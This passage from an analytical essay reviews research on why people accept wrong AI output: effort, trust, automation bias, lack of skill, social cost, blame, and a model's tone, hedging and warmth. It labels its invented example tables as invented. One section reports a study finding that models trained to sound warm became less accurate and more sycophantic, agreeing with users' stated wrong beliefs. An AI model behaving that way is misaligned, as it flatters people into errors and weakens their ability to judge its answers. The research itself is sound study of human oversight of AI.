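CASA instead predicts that people will hold back whether or not they believe the machine has a mind, because their social reactions to it are automatic. Gambino and colleagues' account allows either result, depending on the habits people have learned.

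Humanlike features appear to make people more polite to an AI. Lazebnik and colleagues' participants stayed polite for longer when the AI had a human face as its icon. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) mentions a 25-person experiment in which using voice made people see ChatGPT as more conscious and treat it more politely. But people may be polite out of habit when they talk aloud, so seeing ChatGPT as more conscious may not be why they treated it more politely.

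There is less evidence that humanlike features make people more considerate or deferential. In *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026), 32 people lived with a small robot called Cozmo for three days. Before and after, they chose from sets of everyday objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that Cozmo would choose next. Taking a blue pen was the considerate choice, because it left Cozmo one of each colour. By the third day participants saw the robot as more humanlike, but they were no more considerate towards it. They may have thought that a robot has no use for a pen. A second study used objects that people thought equally valuable to humans and robots. Participants made more considerate choices than in earlier research, but describing the robot in humanlike terms still made no difference.

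Similarly, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that making AI advisers look human had no systematic effect on how much people relied on them. A human face might therefore make Dana say "please" more often without making her any more likely to accept the 2 per cent. But an AI can look human without seeming to have a mind, and users in these studies weren't asked whether they thought the AI would mind being doubted.

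### An experiment with visible and private checks

Testing these predictions would require an experiment in which people can check the same claim either openly or in secret. Participants could review a short report like Dana's, with one wrong figure planted in it, and earn a bonus if the version they approve is correct. Everyone would review the same text, but half would read that a colleague called Sam wrote it and the other half that an AI system did.

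Participants would also differ in how they could check a figure. Some could ask the author for its source, and the author would send a document after 30 seconds. Others could open the same document from an archive, also after 30 seconds, without the author finding out. Both checks would take the same time and reveal the same facts, so if participants asked the author less often than they used the archive, effort and usefulness could not explain the gap.

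Heyselaar's experiment shows why the instructions would need to be explicit. Participants would have to know that the AI has no access to the archive, and the researchers would ask afterwards whether they had believed this. They would also need to know that nobody who built or commissioned the AI would see their questions, so that they wouldn't be trying to protect a colleague. Everyone would expect to do a second task with the same author, which would give them some reason to care about the relationship.

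The table shows invented results that would fit each theory. Each percentage is the share of people who check the wrong figure.

| Theory | Colleague, private | Colleague, visible | AI, private | AI, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for character | 60% | 40% | 55% | 52% |
| Automatic social reactions | 60% | 40% | 55% | 35% |

In the first row, being seen to check puts off 20 per cent of people when the author is a colleague but only 3 per cent when it is an AI, a difference of 17 percentage points. In the second row, being seen puts off 20 per cent in both cases. People may check an AI more or less often than a colleague simply because they think it makes more or fewer mistakes, so comparing these gaps is better than counting checks.

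The experiment would need many more people than the early studies of politeness to computers. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 17-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number in each of the four groups would be about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{0.17}\right)^2 \times \sum p(1-p) \approx 271 \times 0.98 \approx 265$$

where p is the share of people who check in each group, and 2.8 is the standard multiplier for those two requirements. That makes about 1,060 people in total, compared with 30 in each of Nass, Moon and Carney's studies.

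After approving or rejecting the report, participants would answer a general question about what they thought of it. If those who could only check openly mentioned as many doubts as the others but had acted on fewer, they had probably held back. If they mentioned fewer doubts, they may have noticed less, or talked themselves out of a suspicion they couldn't check discreetly.

To test whether seeing a mind in the AI matters, the researchers could tell some participants that it may have something like feelings and others that it has none, while describing its accuracy in the same words. Asking people what they believe would be less convincing, because those who see a mind in an AI may also think it is cleverer and so have less reason to doubt it. If respect for character explains the reluctance, the gap between private and visible checks should be wider among participants told that the AI may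 have feelings. That difference would probably be smaller than 17 points, so detecting it would take an even larger sample.

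## What else leads reviewers to accept wrong AI output?

Most people readily correct a chatbot when they notice a mistake, so fear of offending it can't explain many of the mistakes they let through. Under the rule for when to check, Dana compares the expected benefit of a check, p × d × L, with its cost, e + s. The social cost s is only one of these terms, and the others suggest other reasons.

Checking may take the reviewer too much effort (a high e), especially if she has forty other reports to review. She may trust the AI system because it is usually right (a low p). She may lack the skill to recognise an error even when she looks for one (a low d). Or she may never consider whether to check, because she accepts the AI's answer instead of looking for evidence herself, a tendency called automation bias.

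These explanations predict different behaviour. If effort is the problem, people should check more when checks are quick and less when they have more work. If their trust is justified, they should spend less time checking reliable systems without missing more errors. If automation bias is the cause, they should accept wrong output even when the evidence against it is easy to find. If they lack skill, they should check and still approve the error. These patterns should not depend on whether anyone can see the check, whereas social cost should mainly deter visible checks.

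Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because they record only whether people followed the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research and found that nearly every study measured reliance on the AI's answer, while few measured whether people doubted or checked it.

### How often leading models are wrong

Whether trust is justified depends partly on how often AI systems make mistakes. One current measure is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate among leading models, 4 per cent at certain settings.

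Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79 per cent of all the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That means it guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The two Gemini models give wrong answers to at most 4 per cent of all questions, but they answer fewer correctly.

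Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so models probably make fewer mistakes in routine work, but these rates are still high enough to matter. In Dana's invented case, the threshold for checking was 1.9 per cent without awkwardness and 5.6 per cent with it. She would question a claim with a 12 per cent chance of being wrong despite the awkwardness, but it would stop her from questioning one with a 4 per cent chance. Better models could therefore make social cost more important for a while, until their error rates fall so low that she wouldn't check even without the awkwardness.

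Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend looking for an error:

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right), \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

V* is the best checking time, and q is the chance that a draft contains an error. κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the time lost if the error is missed, and R is the time it takes to repair it, all in minutes. When q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent.

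By this formula, a reviewer should spend about 13 minutes on a draft with a 12 per cent chance of an error and 8 minutes on one with a 4 per cent chance. In both cases, the reviewer misses errors in 0.85 per cent of drafts, because they stop when the remaining risk is too small to be worth another minute. Justified trust should therefore save time without letting more errors through. Someone who mistakes a 12 per cent error rate for 1.2 per cent will check for less than two minutes and miss errors in about 8.5 per cent of drafts.

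A reviewer who bears only part of the harm from mistakes can look just as trusting. If Dana loses 150 minutes to a missed error instead of 600, q† rises to 3.6 per cent, and she should spend only about half a minute on the draft with a 4 per cent chance of an error. Reviewers may also relax after a dozen good reports, which are weak evidence of a low error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is below 0.85 per cent, someone would have to check about 352 drafts and find no errors.

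Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, not people. When he told a reviewer that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

People also seem to use advice more when they think its source is good at the task. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave participants identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or other people, and told both groups that the source was 80 per cent accurate. When dating paintings, participants changed their answers 52 per cent of the time after AI advice and 46 per cent after human advice. When spotting sarcasm, they did so 34 per cent of the time after AI advice and 40 per cent after human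 advice. In each task, they made more use of the source that most of them expected to do better. Politeness towards people would have favoured the human advice in both tasks, though participants had little reason to be polite to advisers they never met.

### When the evidence is a click away

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded checking directly. 308 American adults answered eight two-choice factual questions, each after seeing a response from an AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. Four of its eight responses included links to real, generally accurate sources.

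Participants opened a source in only 26 per cent of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Social cost probably doesn't explain this, since opening a link is private and nobody had vouched for Theta. Effort is a better explanation. People who opened a source averaged 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't, and everyone received the same $3.75.

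When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who ignored the sources. The people who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, but the researchers also randomly chose which responses had links, which allows a fairer comparison. When a wrong response had no explanation, adding links raised the share of correct answers from 22 to 32 per cent.

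Most people who opened a source for a wrong response still chose the wrong answer. Some may not have read it properly or understood it. The researchers also chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong without help, so participants may have been relying on their own hunches as much as on Theta.

People may well check more when an observer expects them to, provided that the observer didn't write the answer. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources 64 per cent of the time, although the tasks and participants were different.

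People checked more often in an experiment on medical questions but still accepted many errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight difficult questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the AI's links or use a search box before choosing between two answers. Those who saw the AI's answers without confidence scores opened links on 56 per cent of questions and ran searches on 34 per cent. Even so, they accepted about half of the wrong answers, as they would have by guessing. Lack of skill explains this better than lack of effort. One participant, for example, reported "carefully verifying information through web search" but got half the questions right.

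Another group saw each answer broken into linked claims with confidence scores. They opened links on only 32 per cent of questions and searched on 25 per cent. This fits automation bias, because they seem to have relied on the AI's confidence scores instead of outside evidence. But their final answers were about as accurate as the first group's, so they may just have skipped checks that weren't helping.

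*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on 122 questions for which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. That could be automation bias, or the questions may have been too hard for them. Paying people for accuracy can help distinguish lack of effort from lack of skill, because a bonus can make them try harder but can't give them knowledge they lack. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), such payments made people less willing to rely on AI advice and more likely to answer correctly, so at least some of the mistakes they made without payment were avoidable.

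Reviewers can check AI output and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent, and logged their actions and tracked their gaze. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a hidden defect that the standard tests didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even though many felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, others ran checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and a few had the evidence but misread it.

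Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the system had been right several times. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, saying this "snapped me out of it". People have reason to trust a system that has repeatedly been right, but they also get less practice at finding errors.

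People may check AI answers less often than they say they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of users said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51 per cent said they did so selectively and 11 per cent said never. But in the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on only about 12 per cent of ChatGPT's references and less than a quarter of those on each of the other platforms. The two studies had different participants, and people can verify an answer without clicking on its references.

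Many chatbot answers contain no links for readers to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply. About 32 per cent invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address, although the saved records may have lost some links. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of their replies. The records don't show how many of the other users checked the answer elsewhere.

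### When AI writes faster than people can review

At work, AI can also produce more than reviewers have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before the changes are added to the product.

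By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
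| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had limited time for detailed comments and approved most of the extra work without any. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total volume also grew, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

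Despite this, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the automated reviewers may have caught many errors. But it doesn't show that human checking was unnecessary, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change. If the share of faulty changes doubled and the chance of noticing a fault halved, the share reversed would stay the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

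A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and had nothing to add, so silent approval doesn't prove that they skipped the check. The company had also begun deliberately routing some changes around human reviewers, which accounts for part of the fall in human review.

The results fit a workload explanation better than special deference to AI. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and they received about 9 per cent more human comments. If reviewers had been accepting AI-written code with less scrutiny, we would expect fewer reviews and comments.

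### The people behind the output

AI output often reaches a reviewer through a colleague who has vouched for it, as Dana's did. The AI's involvement could make it more awkward for Dana to question her colleague, because an error would suggest that he hadn't checked the work. But it could also give them both an excuse, since she can say that the AI must have mixed up the figures.

Surveys of "workslop", poor AI-written work passed between colleagues, suggest that the first effect is common. BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in September 2025. Among those who had received workslop, 22 per cent felt offended and 42 per cent saw the sender as less trustworthy. Recipients also spent time and energy working out how to raise the problem with the sender, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million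 Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*.

This resembles the social cost of checking, though these people had already noticed that the work was poor. The survey doesn't show how many of them decided to say nothing. In Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (2026), more than half of respondents admitted sending such work. Someone who has done so may be reluctant to complain when a colleague does the same.

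Slight evidence from code review suggests that reviewers may drop some of the pleasantries when no colleague wrote the code. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that reviewers' discussions of pull requests written by AI agents were more analytic and less social than usual. But at the company He and colleagues studied, developers submitted the AI's work as their own pull requests, so a reviewer who rejected one was still turning down a colleague.

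The reviewer may also worry about displeasing the manager who chose the tool. The chief technology officer had made merged pull requests the measure of success, so anyone who held one up was slowing progress towards his target. Elsewhere, Shopify has told all employees to use AI effectively, and Coinbase has dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it, according to He and colleagues. These policies are about using AI, but a nervous employee may fear that the boss won't distinguish criticising its output from refusing to use it.

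Reviewers can also stop checking because they see their colleagues skip checks. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which seeing others use AI without checking led more simulated users to stop checking. Making checks easier didn't solve the problem, because users still saw others skipping them. The simulation used no data on real people, but it suggests that Dana may have stayed silent because she assumed nobody checks such reports any more, rather than because she feared her colleague's reaction.

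None of these studies measures how much a human sender reduces checking. Researchers could test this by adapting the proposed experiment with visible and private checks. Everyone would review an AI's report, but half would read that a colleague had approved it and could see any visible checks. If the approval reduced private checks as much as visible ones, reviewers probably checked less because they trusted the colleague's judgement.

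### Blame for overruling an AI

A reviewer who has checked an AI's answer and thinks it is wrong must still decide whether to overrule it. If the reviewer overrules the AI and it turns out to have been right, other people may judge the reviewer harshly.

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the five versions of the case differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

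AZmed, a company that makes AI for radiology, reports that 72.9 per cent of jurors ruled against a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI had found. Jurors were less likely to do so when the AI had missed it too, according to Penn State, and knowing the AI's error rates also made them more lenient.

A reviewer who wants to avoid blame may accept answers she thinks are probably wrong. Suppose she expects blame A if she accepts a wrong answer and blame B if she overrules a right one. With p again the chance that the AI is wrong, she should overrule it only when

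$$p > \frac{B}{A + B}$$

If a reviewer wants to minimise blame, and accepting a wrong answer brings as much blame as overruling a right one, she overrules any answer she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If overruling a right answer brings twice as much blame as accepting a wrong one, she overrules only when she thinks the chance of error is above two-thirds, so she accepts an answer that she thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong.

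The juror study supports only part of this calculation. It measured blame for missing a disease but not for treating a healthy patient because of an AI's false alarm, so it can't show which mistake would bring a radiologist more blame. The jurors also read imaginary cases, and the study didn't test whether fear of blame changes what radiologists do.

Blame also differs from the social pressure not to check, because people are blamed for acting on a doubt rather than for looking into one. Fear of blame may even encourage checking. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had examined it twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a healthcare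 journal, that a second reading takes longer but lowers the legal risk.

### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and time pressure | People check less when checks are slow or work piles up. | Human review became less common as each reviewer's load doubled (He and colleagues). Payment for accuracy reduced reliance on AI advice. |
| Justified trust | People spend less time checking reliable systems but let no more errors through. | People use advice more when they expect its source to do well (Vodrahalli and colleagues), but many miss hidden defects while feeling confident (Dissanayake and colleagues). |
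| Automation bias | People accept wrong output even when contrary evidence is easy to reach. | Most of Theta's users never opened a source. Confidence scores for each claim replaced some outside checks (Villavicencio and colleagues). Saving effort could explain both results. |
| Lack of skill | People check and still approve errors. | Participants who could search and open links accepted about half of the wrong medical answers (Villavicencio and colleagues). Programmers ran tests that couldn't expose the defect. |
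| Social cost owed to a colleague or manager | People avoid visible checks but not private ones when someone has vouched for the output. | Workers struggle over how to raise poor AI-written work with the sender (Entrepreneur). Auditors ask senior clients fewer questions in person, but no study here tests this with AI output. |
| Blame for overruling an AI | People check but side with the AI when unsure. | Mock jurors are harsher on radiologists who overrule a correct AI (Brown University). The effect on radiologists' own decisions is untested. |

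## Does a model's tone make people check more or less?

Readers rarely know how often an AI is wrong, so they judge its answer partly by how it sounds. "The defect rate is 2 per cent" and "I'm not certain, but the defect rate seems to be 2 per cent" give the same figure, yet a reader might check only one of them.

### How tone enters the decision

Tone can change two terms in the rule for when to check: p, how likely the reader thinks an error is, and s, how awkward a question feels. When Dana saw a 5 per cent chance that the figure was wrong, asking her colleague had an expected benefit of £40 and a cost of £45, so she kept quiet. If he had added that he wasn't sure of the figure, and this had raised p to 0.10, the benefit would have doubled to 0.10 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £80 and she would have asked.

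His hedge might also make her question less awkward, since she would only be agreeing that the figure needs another look. If p stayed at 0.05 but the social cost fell from £30 to £20, the total cost would be £35 and she would ask. We can't tell from her asking whether p or the social cost had changed.

The hedge could lead Dana to ask about the figure more often either because it makes her think an error is more likely or because it makes asking less awkward. Private checks can help separate these explanations, because only the first gives her a new reason to look the figure up without telling anyone.

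Dana probably faces almost no social cost when she questions a chatbot alone, so a confident tone would stop her from checking only if it lowered her estimate of the risk below her 1.9 per cent threshold. We should therefore expect an AI's tone to affect checking mainly by changing how accurate the AI seems.

Many studies of tone can't test whether it changes how much people check, because they record agreement or liking instead of checking. Agreement doesn't show whether someone checked, since a reader may agree with a correct answer after checking it or reject a wrong one on a hunch.

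### Hedging

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recorded both whether people checked an AI's answers and whether they agreed with them. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. Half of these answers began with a first-person hedge for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and with an impersonal hedge for another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were placed at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

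| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Said they used their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the model and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is only weak evidence that the word "I" makes the difference.

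The three groups with AI answers didn't differ significantly in how often they used other sources. But within the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the unhedged ones. One explained, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." They didn't click the AI's own links more often for hedged answers, perhaps because people who doubt an answer also doubt its sources. Since a web search is private, the extra searches suggest that hedging made errors seem more likely, not that it made asking questions less awkward.

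Participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore prefer confident-sounding answers.

Small changes in wording seem to greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 per cent for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The order of similar phrases may therefore be partly luck, but the difference between 4 and 96 per cent is not. The figures don't show what people did when they didn't rely on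 an answer.

Hedges can prompt checks only if models use them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research on this, including a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models tend to give decisive answers and use few hedges. In an earlier study, models stated an average confidence of 94 per cent, regardless of how good their explanations were. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that pattern is general, readers get less warning in situations where an error would harm them more.

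### Showing where the doubt lies

Newer experiments test visual displays of a model's confidence rather than hedging phrases. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three such displays with people judging difficult medical answers. A single score for the whole answer didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or checked it. Shading the model's lowest-confidence words in red raised agreement from 67 to 73 per cent. A warning can therefore make people more trusting, perhaps because they assume the unshaded words are reliable.

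People checked less when they saw a score for each claim, but they checked wrong answers more often than correct ones. They ran web searches for roughly 15 per cent of the correct answers and a third of the wrong ones, while people who saw no scores checked both about equally often. Checking less may do no harm if readers skip the unnecessary checks, although final answers in this study were no more accurate.

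Interviews in *U-Lens* (2026) help explain why it matters whether a warning identifies the doubtful claim. Users said they weighed how suspicious something looked against how much trouble it would be to check. They found suspicious details fairly easy to verify, but when a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely tried to check every claim in it. A general warning raises p, but it can also raise e, the effort of checking, because the reader doesn't know where to start. Dana would have to check every figure after reading "This report may contain errors", but only one after reading "I found no source for the 2 per cent".

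### Hedges in real conversations

Biswas and Lin looked at whether users question hedged answers more often in ordinary use. They searched chatbot answers for hedging words, then had an AI model label each user's next message. A message counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction.

Users had 10 per cent higher odds of checking a hedged answer rather than accepting it, and 4 per cent higher odds of challenging it. They questioned or disputed 28.7 per cent of answers overall, so a hedge would raise that to only about 30 per cent. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because chatbots may hedge more on hard questions, which users would query anyway.

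In technical help, users were more likely to check a hedged answer but less likely to challenge it. This might be because a hedged answer contains no firm claim to contradict, so users ask "are you sure?" instead of writing "that's wrong".

Biswas and Lin also tested how well they could predict a user's next move. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the features of the answer scored 0.55. Predictions based on the topic, the purpose of the user's first message and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59. Both scores are close to guessing, but what the user wants seems to matter at least as much as how the answer sounds.

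### Warmth

A friendly manner could make Dana more or less willing to ask. She may find asking less awkward because she expects a friendly colleague to take a question well, or she may feel that she has more goodwill to lose. She may also assume that someone who is kind to her is trying to get things right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues similarly that a chatbot's expressions of empathy and helpfulness affect how competent and trustworthy users think it is.

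*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects checking. It found no link between warmth and any kind of checking it measured, and no significant difference in overall accuracy. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more if it was warm. Only seven participants mentioned its warmth when they described how they reached their answers.

Most participants had taken deliberate steps, such as fact-checking, to avoid relying too much on the chatbot. The study suggests that when sources conflicted, warmth nudged them towards the chatbot's version without their noticing. If so, warmth reduced d, the chance that a check exposes the error, because people gave less weight to the contrary evidence they found. It would not have worked by making errors seem too unlikely to check or by making checking too awkward.

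An experiment that counted only checks would have missed this. One that measured only agreement might have blamed it on laziness.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Warmth can also make the answers worse. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

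Before they were trained for warmth, the original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

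To test whether any extra training would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score. So most of the warm models could still answer correctly but did so less reliably in conversation.

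All five are older models, including GPT-4o, and developers may since have found ways to train for warmth without this cost. The experiment also involved no readers. To see how the errors might combine with readers' behaviour, suppose that a model writes 1,000 figures and gets 50 wrong, and that warmth adds another 70 errors, close to the average rise. The other numbers in this table are made up:

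| Model and readers | Errors | Share of figures checked | Share of errors caught when checked | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 40% | 80% | 34 |
| Warm model, same checking | 120 | 40% | 80% | 82 |
| Warm model, readers discount what they find | 120 | 40% | 60% | 91 |
| Warm model, readers check half as often | 120 | 20% | 80% | 101 |

Most of the harm in this example comes from the model's extra mistakes. Its lower accuracy adds 48 missed errors. If warmth also halved the amount of checking, which *The Decision to Verify* gives no reason to expect, that would add only 19 more. Warmth can harm readers both by making models less accurate and by making readers less careful, but the evidence for the first effect is much better.

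### Courtesy doesn't excuse visible errors

In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested whether good manners make people overlook mistakes. If they do, a polite robot that makes errors should get better reviews than a curt one that works. In two studies, 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds worked with a mobile robot or a robotic arm. The polite version greeted them, offered choices and avoided imposing on them. The strict version did none of these things but wasn't rude.

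Participants liked the polite robot best when it made no mistakes. But in both studies, they rated a strict robot that worked correctly above a polite one that made errors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that courtesy may make a faulty robot more frustrating.

These studies collected ratings and didn't record whether people checked for errors. People can often see when a robot has done the wrong thing, but a false figure in a well-written report looks just like a true one. The studies are good evidence that courtesy doesn't make people forgive an error they have noticed, but they don't show whether it makes people less likely to look for one.

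People also disagree about which tone is appropriate. In *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment*, Yang (2026) ran scenario experiments with American consumers and found that a formal tone worked better with those who saw AI as a kind of servant. People were more likely to see it that way if they paid for it or if communication was one-way. Yang measured attitudes and intentions, so we don't know whether these people would check a formal or a casual assistant more. Under politeness theory, they should find both easy to question, because a servant has little power over them.

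### Advisers who show trust

Advisers may gain more influence by trusting their listeners than by being polite to them. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports four experiments and a workplace scenario study, with 1,599 people in total. The first experiment began with a trust game in which each participant's partner had 10 points and sent the participant either all of them or just one.

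The same partner then advised them on a guessing task. Participants saw a grid for one second and guessed which of two colours filled more of it. The adviser had studied it for eight seconds. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to the adviser's colour 62.5 per cent of the time if the adviser had trusted them and 37.6 per cent if the adviser had not.

Following the adviser was sensible in this case. In a later experiment, some advisers had seen less information than the people they advised. Participants should have moved their estimates about 31 per cent of the way towards the advice, but those whose adviser had trusted them moved significantly further, so trust made people follow bad advice as well as good.

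Haran and Weisel considered two explanations, which match the two ways that tone might discourage a check. People may think an adviser who trusts them is more competent, which would lower p, or they may want to return the favour, which would raise the social cost of disagreeing. Another of their experiments helps distinguish the two explanations by including people who had only watched the adviser trust or distrust someone else, and so had no favour to return.

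| Whom the adviser had trusted or distrusted | Weight given to a distrusting adviser | Weight given to a trusting adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Someone else | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Trust still made a difference when no favour was owed, so reciprocity can't be the whole explanation. The effect was larger among people whom the adviser had trusted directly (0.20 versus 0.11), which suggests that reciprocity may play a part, but the difference was not statistically significant.

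The advisers were people who had risked money, whereas a chatbot that writes "I trust your judgement" risks nothing, so users may give the remark less weight. The experiments also measured how much people followed advice, and gave them no way to check it.

Flattery might work in a similar way. If a chatbot tells Dana that she has a sharp eye for figures, she may think better of its judgement or feel ungracious about doubting it, even though she has learned nothing about its accuracy. In Eutsler and colleagues' experiment, an auditor's compliment made clients resent his questions less. With a flattering chatbot, the compliment would go to the person who is supposed to do the checking.

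Agreement is probably riskier than praise, because people have little reason to check an answer that confirms what they already think. If Dana's colleague asks a chatbot whether 2 per cent sounds right and it agrees, he may treat its reply as a second opinion when it only repeats his own. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models are more prone to this kind of sycophancy, but their results don't show how often it misleads readers.

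### Apologies

When a chatbot admits a mistake, its user learns that it can be wrong, so p should rise. If an apology restores the user's confidence without making the chatbot more accurate, it undoes that useful lesson. Suppose an error raises Dana's estimate of the risk from 5 to 10 per cent. An apology that brings it back to 5 per cent halves the benefit she expects from her next check, from £80 to £40.

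In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between a chatbot's apologies in three invented conversations. In the first, the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a girl because of a gender stereotype. In another, it had made up an academic reference, and in the third it had got the time of a reservation wrong. The options were a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that focused on the harm, and one that explained how the error had happened.

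Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the more emotional apology for the stereotype and had no clear preference for the invented reference. The chatbot fixed its error in every case. The researchers measured which apology people liked, not whether they would check the next answer.

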